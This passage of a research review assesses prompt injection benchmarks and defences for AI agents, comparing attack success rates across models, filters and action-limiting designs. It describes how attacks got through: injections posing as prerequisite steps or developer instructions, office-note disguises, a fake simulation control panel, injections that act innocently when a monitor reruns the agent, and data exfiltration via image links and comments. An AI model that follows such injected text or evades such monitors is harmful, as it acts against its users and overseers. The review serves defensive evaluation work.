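| Claude Opus 5, IPI benchmark | a set of 1,130 attacks | 15 | – | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | – | – | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | – | 200 | off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | – | 200 | on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | – | 200 | off | 0% |
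| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's test | a general adaptive attacker | 150 | – | 40% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI's test | GPT-Red | – | – | 84% |

Ranking the models by the last column would be a mistake, because the rate for Opus 4.6 alone ranges from 0% to 78.6% depending on what the agent was doing. VentureBeat notes that the Opus 4.6 system card separates the results by surface, number of attempts and use of safeguards. Without that breakdown, Anthropic could have published almost any rate between 0% and 78.6% by choosing how many tests of each kind to average.

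The two results for the graphical interface at 200 attempts also seem to rest on few scenarios. Both rates match fractions of 14 (11/14 and 8/14), so the test may have had only 14 scenarios, or a small multiple of that. If it had 14, attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with the safeguards, and a 95% interval for the protected agent's rate would be about 29% to 82%. The safeguards probably helped, but the figures don't show by how much.

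Comparing successive models is risky too. An earlier VentureBeat article gives Opus 4.5 an ASR of 0% in computer use with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting. With the same setting on a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6. The newer model may be more vulnerable, or it may have faced a stronger attacker or harder scenarios. Unless the attacker and scenarios stayed the same, readers can't tell which from the two rates.

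Even the label on a rate can be unreliable. The same VentureBeat article attributes Opus 4.5's rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% to coding environments, while The Decoder presents them as results from Gray Swan's general benchmark. VentureBeat's label would mean that Anthropic cut a 63% vulnerability rate in coding to zero with its next model. If The Decoder is right, the two results come from different tests and don't show such an improvement.

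Anthropic has also changed its main benchmark. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the IPI benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. Anthropic developed the new test with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Replacing an easy test makes sense, but an older model's rate on the old benchmark can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0% on the new one to measure progress.

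Results within the new benchmark are easier to compare because every model gets the same 15 attempts in the figures that Schneier on Security quotes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

| Model | ASR at 15 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

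Breaking one of 28 scenarios would give a rate of 3.6%, so Opus 5's 2.0% can't be the share of scenarios broken in a single set of 15 attempts. Anthropic presumably averaged over many possible sets, as the estimator with combinations does. This gives a more precise figure for the 28 scenarios, but 28 is still a small sample of what agents do, so the gap between 2.0% and 2.6% is weak evidence of a real difference.

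The gap between Claude and the other companies' models is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. The main reservation is that Anthropic helped design the benchmark and published its competitors' results. The comparison would be more convincing if an outside group repeated it, preferably with attacks that none of the companies had seen.

The system card also describes Sol as ten times as likely as Opus 5 to be successfully attacked, but that ratio applies to 15 attempts. If every case were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, 200 attempts would break Sol in about 95% of cases and Opus 5 in about 24%, a ratio of about four. Real cases differ in difficulty, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they show that a claim such as "ten times safer" needs to include the number of attempts.

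Meta's comparison in *Muse Glimmer 30B* holds more conditions constant. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked all three models on the same 949 cases, with the same limit on revisions and the same rule-based success check.

| Model | ASR | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 25.6% | 90.8% |
| Muse Glimmer | 28.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.3% | 92.7% |

If the 949 cases were independent, chance alone could easily move each rate by about 3 points in either direction, and the difference between two models by about 4. The true margins are somewhat wider because cases share tasks and goals. Gemma's lead of 2.8 points over Muse Glimmer is therefore inconclusive, while Qwen's higher rate is almost certainly real under these conditions. Meta had trained Muse Glimmer to resist injections in simulated tool use, so its failure to beat Gemma is mildly disappointing, though Meta deserves some credit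 for publishing the result.

The report is less clear about how many attempts the attacker gets. Its results table uses the label ASR@5, but the test description allows up to six iterations. This may mean that the attacker writes a first version and revises it five times. The report also mentions a lightweight safety mechanism that works while the model is running, but its description of the injection test doesn't state whether Meta had turned it on.

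Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark, but their respective rates of 28.4% and 16.5% don't show whether distillation made the model less secure. Muse Spark faced a different set of attacks on different tasks, with 15 attempts instead of six.

OpenAI's and Google's results are even harder to compare with Anthropic's, because the attackers and scenarios differed. VentureBeat compared the system cards for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that Anthropic reported success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. Jailbreak figures can't substitute for missing results on indirect injection.

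Some of the newest claims compare a model with its predecessors without giving a vulnerability rate. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. It also says the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the agent tests. An injection rate measures only how often an agent follows injected instructions, so it can fall even as the agent becomes more willing to help a malicious user.

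In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. Damianakis and Psounis provide an outside measurement of that model, in which AutoPI broke 6 of 97 AgentDojo scenarios (6.2%). The 95% interval for that search and those scenarios is about 2% to 13%.

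## What adaptive tests found about defences

Designers of prompt injection defences often test them on attack texts from earlier papers, or run a standard optimizer with little compute. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences much harder in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, adapted it to how the defence works and ran it with a lot of compute. The attacks got past all twelve defences, and succeeded at least 90% of the time against most of them. The paper has since appeared at USENIX Security 2026, an academic conference.

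### Ten injection defences and two jailbreak defences

Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The new attacks beat them 98% and 100% of the time, but those results don't bear on agents that read hostile data. The other ten defences target prompt injection:

- Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
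- StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- ProtectAI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, which use a separate model to detect injections.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test hidden from the attacker. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, MELON concludes that the calls came from an injection.

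The researchers used gradient search only on RPO. They attacked RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel with a model trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the other eight defences on AgentDojo, using an evolutionary search and human attackers. In the evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new injections at a time from a selection of earlier attempts, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries to break each of 80 pairings of a user task with an attacker goal.

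The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, alongside those for AgentDojo's fixed template. The median covers only the cases that the search broke.

| Defence | ASR, fixed template | ASR, search | Median queries to first success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
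| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Meta-SecAlign is itself a model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training, so it isn't in the table. The search succeeded against it in 96% of cases.

Eight of the twelve results are about agents. The tests of StruQ and Data Sentinel involved no agent and no tools. Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, and succeeded every time. The attacker in the Data Sentinel test tried to switch the model from one text-classification task to another, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

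### How the attacks got through

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request to keep it recent in the conversation. Against this defence, the search produced injections that presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to take before it could finish the request. Repeating the request does little to make such injections less convincing.

Against the trained models, the reinforcement-learning attacker often imitated instructions from the developer. Nasr and colleagues compare this with research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection and only training against attacks optimized during the process helped substantially. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red follows the second approach.

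The injections that passed the filters often read like routine office notes, such as a new company rule about keeping records. A filter strict enough to catch them would also remove many legitimate notes. ProtectAI and PIGuard were already removing so much that the agent's utility fell from 74% to 39%.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the optimizer had a description of the defence. Without one, its attacks succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, because some injections happened to work in the real run but not in the summarising run. After the researchers provided one, the optimizer wrote injections that told the agent to behave innocently if its task was to summarise, and the rate rose to 95%.

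### What human attackers added

More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes by writing injections for AgentDojo cases. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. The participants and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of case, model and defence. The participants as a group broke all of them, while the search broke 69%.

The comparison favours the humans, because a case counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two cases more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. The human attackers as a group found weaknesses that one automated run missed, but there is little evidence that a skilled individual does better than the search.

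The competition also recorded the share of submissions that succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut this share from 11.1% to 0.4%, so attackers needed far more tries. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Each figure comes from a single pairing of user task and attacker goal, and different people may have submitted different numbers of attempts, so the rise doesn't establish that PromptGuard makes agents easier to attack.

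### Was the test too strong?

Ma and colleagues consider the test neither reproducible nor scalable. They say the optimizer had both expert advice and inside information about the defences.

The complaint about reproducibility is partly justified. The reinforcement-learning attacker started from a private model with no safety training, which outsiders can't obtain, and Damianakis and Psounis found no public code for the search. The point about human help looks weaker. The October 2025 version of the paper treats the competition as a separate attack and says the search tried its strategies without human guidance, although people did edit the optimizer's instructions. The objection also overstates how much the strong access mattered. None of the attacks on injection defences used gradients, and the search beat MELON in three-quarters of cases before it was given any information about MELON.

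Nasr and colleagues deliberately chose a strong attacker to test whether each defence is effective. They argue that a defence doesn't provide real security if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors. That is a reasonable standard for a defence that claims to stop prompt injection, but a company can't learn from it how often the defence would stop an attacker with less information and fewer attempts.

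### The same question with a weaker attacker

AutoDojo, with its limited feedback and small budget, comes closer to answering that question. Ma and colleagues used it on ten defences, five models and six task suites, three from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn. Spotlighting, PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI had also been among the twelve. The other six were:

- Reminder, which puts a sentence before each tool result telling the agent not to follow instructions in it;
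- DataFilter, a language model that rewrites tool results to remove injections;
- Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict what the agent can do.

On the AgentDojo suites with GPT-4o-mini as the target, the results were as follows.

| Defence | ASR, fixed template | ASR, AutoDojo | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
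| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard looked perfect when tested with the fixed template. Ma and colleagues describe a case where the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose text the attacker controls. The template gives the agent direct orders, so PIGuard deleted nearly all of it. AutoDojo instead generated a plausible bill that named the attacker's account as the payee. None of its sentences read like an order to an AI, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

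It's debatable whether that attack was entirely a prompt injection. Under MetaPI's owner-authority rule, a bill may state who should receive the money. But this bill also specified a payment reference that would reveal a detail from the user's transaction history, which is outside a bill's authority. A filter that looks for instructions is unlikely to catch either part, because a false account number looks the same as a real one.

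### What counts as a failure

A defence can let many attacks through and still help. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded about half as often with PIGuard as with no defence, and less than a third as often with ProtectAI. Both filters were much weaker against these attacks than against the fixed template, but the stronger objection to them is that each reduced the agent's utility by roughly a third.

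Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much clearer failure. The search succeeded in 99% of cases with Spotlighting and 100% without it, and needed a median of 14 queries instead of 13. Even the fixed template worked almost as well with Spotlighting as without it. Nasr and colleagues mention static attack success rates as low as 1% against the prompting defences, but in their detailed results that figure is for Spotlighting combined with Meta-SecAlign, a model on which the template succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting.

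Meta-SecAlign mainly increased the number of queries an attack needed. The search broke it in 96% of cases, compared with 100% for ordinary Llama, but the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37. PIGuard had a similar effect on Gemini, raising the median from 13 to 46, and 29% of cases survived the whole search. Extra queries hinder an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the agent much less than one who must send each attempt to a real victim, who might notice repeated strange emails.

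In other tests, the attack success rate was low mainly because of the model rather than the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the template succeeded in 0.3% of cases and AutoDojo in 1.8%. PIGuard lowered AutoDojo's rate to 0.8%, a difference of about four cases out of 389. A designer who tested PIGuard only on this model could have reported a success rate below 1% and credited the filter with a result that was mostly due to the model. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the template also never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, although their search succeeded in 75% of the undefended cases.

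A defence's effect also depends on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. They expect that a larger budget would close the gap. They may be right, but they haven't shown it.

AutoDojo's results for Reminder, a one-sentence warning about untrusted text, support the same conclusion. Reminder helped only modestly on GPT-4o-mini, but it cut AutoDojo's attack success rate from 8.7% to 2.1% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 16.5% to 5.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, with no loss of utility on either. On DeepSeek, it did better than PIGuard, which let through 10.5% of attacks and halved the agent's utility. Perhaps newer models are better at following such warnings. A stronger attacker might well defeat Reminder, but a designer proposing an elaborate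 filter should at least compare it with a one-sentence warning.

### Why limits on actions held up better

The optimizer can only change the wording of an injection, which is enough to beat a defence based on wording but doesn't help much against one that checks something else.

Progent's language model decides which tool calls the user's request allows, and a program based on fixed rules blocks the rest. ROPE traces where the important values in a tool call came from. If the email assistant tries to send a bank statement to an address it found in a supplier's message, ROPE blocks the call, however the message is worded, because the user never supplied that address.

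CaMeL goes furthest of these defences. It has one language model write a short program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. A second model reads that data but can't call tools. An injection can therefore corrupt the information the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program. CaMeL also checks the source of each value in a tool call against a set of security rules.

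DRIFT was somewhat easier to attack because it relies on a language model's judgement while the agent is running. The model checks whether each action fits the plan and whether text in the data conflicts with the user's task, and an optimizer can learn to pass these checks. AutoDojo more than doubled the template's success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the highest of the three rates was only 9.0%.

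These designs reduce utility because many legitimate tasks also require the agent to act on outside data. For example, an assistant can't pay a bill without taking the account number from it. CaMeL lowered utility by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model, and DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Progent and ROPE reduced performance less. Ma and colleagues report drops of no more than 7 points, which is true of the three models they focus on. In the full results, performance on DeepSeek V4 Flash fell by nearly 11 points with Progent and about 16 with ROPE.

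Progent's advantage over a filter didn't carry over to AgentDyn, where tasks are more open-ended and the necessary tools are harder to predict. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks with no defence but only 6.7% with Progent. AutoDojo still succeeded in 12.7% of cases against Progent, not far below its 14.8% against PIGuard, a filter that preserved more utility.

On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the ROPE defence held AutoDojo's attack success rate to 2.9% while reducing utility by only about 3 points, though the loss was nearly 12 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is the most promising result in the study, but four of AutoDojo's six authors also created ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing. Two of them also worked on PIGuard and DRIFT, and to their credit they published poor results for a filter they had helped design.

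Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have required writing detailed security rules for each suite. They cite the AgentDyn paper, which found that with CaMeL every model had an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero, meaning that the agents were secure but couldn't complete any of their tasks.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their study because an injection that arrives after the agent has made its plan can't succeed in most of the cases they chose. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where the plan depends on outside data. Another useful test would be to give the attacker the security rules. Ma and colleagues say that CaMeL and ROPE resist rewording as long as their rules are correct, so an attacker who knew the rules would look for a harmful action they don't cover, but neither group tested this.

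### When the adaptive rate was lower

Although AutoDojo adapts its attacks, it often had a lower success rate than the fixed template. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, the template succeeded in 50.4% of cases and AutoDojo in 34.7%.

Most of the large gaps appear where there is no defence or a weak one. The template is a blunt command, which is enough against a model that readily obeys commands. AutoDojo tends to write injections that blend into the document, which helps against a filter but makes the instruction less forceful. The search also couldn't fall back on the template, because it was banned from returning a starting text unchanged.

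An attacker who could use either the template or AutoDojo against Progent on GPT-4o-mini would succeed in at least 8.2% of cases, and in as many as 15.9% if the two succeeded in entirely different cases.

Progent's 8.2% and 7.7% differ by only two cases out of 389, and Ma and colleagues ran each test once, so gaps this small don't need an explanation.

### How precisely the user states the task

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content.

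- In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, as in a request to change an address to the one in the message.
- In a parameter-open task, the user names the action but leaves some details to be found, as in a request to pay the bill in a particular file.
- In an action-open task, the user leaves the action itself to outside content, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

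With GPT-4o-mini as the target, the attack success rates were as follows.

| Defence and attack | Action-open | Parameter-open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fixed template | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| None, AutoDojo | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard, AutoDojo | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| DataFilter, AutoDojo | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| ProtectAI, AutoDojo | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Progent, AutoDojo | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
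| ROPE, AutoDojo | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

Ma and colleagues' explanation is plausible. If the user has asked the agent to work through a list, an extra item only has to look like another entry, not a command, so a filter has no basis for removing it. Progent often responds to such vague requests by allowing only tools that read data. This stops the attacker, but it also stops the agent from completing any item that requires a change, unless Progent later relaxes the policy.

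The action-open figures come from only four AgentDojo tasks, which produce 24 cases, so PIGuard's 54.2% is 13 successes. Three of the four tasks are in the Slack suite, which has no fully specified tasks, and none are in Travel. Some of the difference between kinds of task could therefore be a difference between suites. Banking is the only suite with all three kinds, and it shows the same order, with rates of 66.7%, 23.2% and 13.9% for AutoDojo on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its action-open rate comes from a single user task.

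AgentDyn has twelve action-open tasks and 114 cases, and its results are less consistent. With the fixed template and no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini followed the expected order, succeeding most often on action-open tasks (73.7%), then parameter-open (58.0%) and fully specified ones (23.6%). On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded most often on parameter-open tasks (68.3%), then action-open (57.0%) and fully specified ones (20.6%). The best-supported finding is that attacks succeed much less often when the user states everything. It is uncertain whether leaving the action open is worse than leaving a detail open.

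AgentDyn's everyday-errands suite didn't show the pattern. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in over 66% of cases in every category. Ma and colleagues found in the logs that the agent made similar tool calls whatever the category, so it encountered injections about equally often. This suggests another explanation for the overall finding. An agent with precise instructions may be safer partly because it reads less outside text, not only because it is harder to persuade. Comparing only the runs in which the agent read the injection would help separate the two effects.

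### Later tests of the same defences

In 2026, Damianakis and Psounis tested the defences Progent, DRIFT and ROPE on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B. They took injections that had worked on the undefended model and replayed each one once, unchanged, against each defence. On the 351 cases that all three defences support, 7.7% of the injections still worked against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE.

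Every one of these injections had succeeded without a defence, so the defences stopped at least nine in ten attacks. However, the optimizer had no chance to adapt, and Damianakis and Psounis treat the attack success rates as lower bounds. The defences also lowered utility by 18 to 32 points. That is far more than Progent and ROPE lowered it on most of the models in Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, and it weakens the case that either one protects an agent with little loss of utility.

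Damianakis and Psounis also cite ASPIRE, a 2026 red-teaming system that counts distinct vulnerabilities, each a combination of a harmful result, an attack method and an environment. MELON removed 18.8% of these vulnerabilities, PIGuard 12.5% and Spotlighting 7.3%. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate the most, but none of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked, so a filter can evidently block many attempts and still leave an attacker with the same range of methods.

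A designer could train a filter on the injections that AutoDojo finds. Ma and colleagues think this is worth doing, since the filter would then recognise a wider range of attacks. But AutoDojo could then search for injections that get past the improved filter. Ma and colleagues doubt that any defence based on detecting hostile text can stay ahead of attackers, because they can always adapt to the latest version.

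## How far the measured rate applies to real attacks

A successful injection in a harness shows that one version of an agent can fail under certain conditions. It doesn't show how often the agent will fail in real use, because the harness sets the attacker's skill, the user's requests and the safeguards around the model. Any of these can make the measured rate lower or higher than the real one, and a single test can contain errors in both directions.

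### Why a low rate can miss weaknesses

An optimizer tests only a tiny fraction of the possible injections, so a better one may exist than the best it finds. The success rate of its best injection, measured on fresh rollouts so that luck during the search doesn't inflate it, is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the same access could achieve. The achievable rate may be much higher if the optimizer is weak, the query budget is small or the harness leaves out an injection point.

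In an example from Ma and colleagues, the target was DeepSeek V4 Pro with the PIGuard filter installed. The fixed template never succeeded, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a rate of 0%. AutoDojo then succeeded in 8.2% of cases against the same model and filter. The 8.2% is also a lower bound, since AutoDojo writes only a handful of new texts.

The choice of attacker goals also matters. Many suites use fixed goals that have little to do with the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) also tested near-target goals, which stay close to the user's task but make the result incorrect or harmful. The table gives the share of AgentDojo cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

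| Model | Fixed goal | Near-target, incorrect | Near-target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |

A model may have learned to ignore strange requests without learning to notice a small change to an ordinary one. Some of the incorrect results may be plain false data, which could fool a human too. The rates also count only injections that the agent reached. Even so, a developer who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only on fixed goals would have missed most of the failures.

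An agent can also avoid an attack by hesitating. In tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, and in the transcripts the agent often put off payments because the request left out details. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. This makes sense for testing a defence, because a defence can't lower a rate that is already zero. But asking the user is a real protection when the user is there to answer, so results with the added instruction apply mainly to agents that work unattended.

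### Why a rate can be too high

Suppose a harness places each injection in a message that a company's email assistant always opens, and 20% of the injections get the assistant to forward a bank statement. In the company's real mailbox, the assistant opens only half of such messages, and a rule on outgoing mail blocks 90% of attachments to unknown addresses. If these steps are independent, the real success rate is 20% × 50% × 10%, or 1%. An attacker who knew about the mail rule might find an address it allows, so the company shouldn't rely on the 1% either.

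Implausible user tasks can have a similar effect. AutoDojo's banking rates on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash are 66.7% for action-open tasks, 23.2% for parameter-open tasks and 13.9% for fully specified ones. A suite with equal numbers of each would have an overall rate of 34.6%. If only 5% of real requests were action-open, 35% parameter-open and 60% fully specified, the rate would be 19.8%. Nobody has published the true proportions for a deployed agent in enough detail to make this correction.

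Many harnesses also test a model without the safeguards that a finished product adds. Anthropic tested its browser agent with and without safeguards, using an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. The rates are shares of the attacks each model encountered.

| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
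| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards reduced the rate by at least 80% for every model, whereas the old ones had reduced it only a little. The first column is relevant to someone building a product directly on one of these models, but it would greatly overstate the danger to users of Anthropic's browser extension. But Anthropic ran the attacks itself, so an outside attacker might do better against the new safeguards.

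### The Gray Swan competition

The largest public test of indirect injection used human attackers instead of an optimizer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition on Gray Swan's platform, with $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

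The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-using assistants, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer screen. The published results leave out four of these, which were part of a trial round. In each scenario, the participant controlled part of one email, file, web page or similar source. The participant could read the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to cause. The agent then had one turn to respond, in which it could make several tool calls.

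An attack normally also had to stay hidden from the user. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked the tool calls, and a judge model scored the final reply for signs of the attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared eight earlier agent benchmarks and found that none required concealment, although users often read only the final reply.

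This requirement lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on its reply, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% of the attempts in which it carried out the action passed the check, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. An attacker who wants a payment to go through may not care whether the user finds out afterward.

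The success rates were 1.0% and 1.3% for the other Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and 4.8% for Kimi K2. These are shares of all attempts, including early drafts that participants never submitted for judging. As a share of the 67,634 submissions, the overall rate is 12.8% instead of 3.2%. Participants chose what to submit after reading the agent's response, so the higher figure partly reflects their selection.

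Opus 4.5 also looks much less secure when success is measured per scenario instead of per attempt. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, roughly 320 per scenario, and broke 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). They broke all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most models, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate until the end, so more time would probably have produced more.

Real attackers rarely know as much about the conversation as the participants did, so the measured rates are higher than an outsider could expect. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That claim is too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same knowledge could have succeeded more often.

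Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models performed best. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes it unlikely that people went easier on any company's models. They also asked vendors to switch off their filters, so the results apply more to models than to products.

### How the attacks transferred

After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks succeeded most often against Qwen3 VL (53%) and least often against Opus 4.5 (2.5%). Of the 44 replayed attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus.

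The paper suggests that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but the 44 attacks came from the minority of scenarios in which anyone broke Opus, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model. Comparing attacks on Opus and Qwen within the same scenarios would help distinguish the two explanations.

The 95 published Qwen attacks failed on every closed model, but they are poor evidence about transfer in general. Gray Swan appears to have picked them for release because they didn't transfer. In the replays, many other attacks on Qwen did work on weaker closed models.

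### What human attackers add

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that human competitions are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks. People can come up with new kinds of attack, while an optimizer that starts from old attacks tends to produce variations on them.

The competition's most widely successful template told the agent that it was inside a simulated environment and gave it a fake control panel. Dziemian and colleagues identified 63 versions of this template, all written by one participant, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants found templates that worked across many cases.

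The competition had no automated attacker, so it can't show how many of these ideas an automated search would have missed. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the human group beat the search but the best individual barely did, so much of the human advantage may come from having hundreds of people with different ideas.

A company can't hold a competition before every software update, and the attackers' effort is hard to repeat. In the Gray Swan competition, for example, participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. A harness can start from the best human attacks and test them and their variations under the same conditions on each new version.

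### Simulated and deployed systems

Some security researchers doubt that benchmarks can tell us much about deployed systems. One argument concerns GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can set up AI agents to sort bug reports or review changes. For an outsider's injection to do serious damage there, four things have to happen:

1. The attacker's action starts the agent.
2. The agent reads the attacker's text.
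3. The model follows it.
4. The agent's permissions allow something harmful.

Critics say many published attacks establish only some of the conditions a real attack needs. Strangers can't trigger most automated agents on GitHub unless the project's owner has changed a setting. By default, an agent's credential covers only one repository and soon expires. In one well-publicised attack, an agent leaked a private repository, but only because its owner had given it access to the whole organisation's code.

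Simulations can also miss attacks that work. In 2023 a researcher showed that an injection could make a chatbot write an image link with private data in its address. The chat application fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. A harness that recorded only the model's tool calls would have missed this leak, because the application sent the data when it displayed the reply.

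In a more recent case on GitHub, an attack failed twice before it worked. The attacker first looked for the credential in the wrong place, and then a firewall blocked an attempt to send it out. The third attempt got it out through a comment on the same project. A simulator without the firewall would have recorded a success too early, and one that didn't store the credential in the same place would have missed the attack.

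These are good reasons not to assume that a benchmark rate applies to a particular product. The critics want detailed, reproducible disclosures of individual vulnerabilities instead. But disclosures can't show which of two models is safer, because researchers mostly publish attacks that worked and rarely say how many attacks they tried in total.

Measuring an improvement also takes many comparable runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a filter has cut the success rate from 20% to 10%, a researcher needs about 200 independent runs with the filter and 200 without it. A live service may change during the test, and its owner may reasonably object to 400 attacks.

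This is the main case for platforms like *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, whose resets, replays and parallel runs make such comparisons practical. Its designers say that copying the interfaces of real services lets security results carry over to those services. Copying should help with attacks that depend on what the agent reads, but it helps less with the GitHub cases, where the outcome depended on credentials, a firewall and a project's settings.

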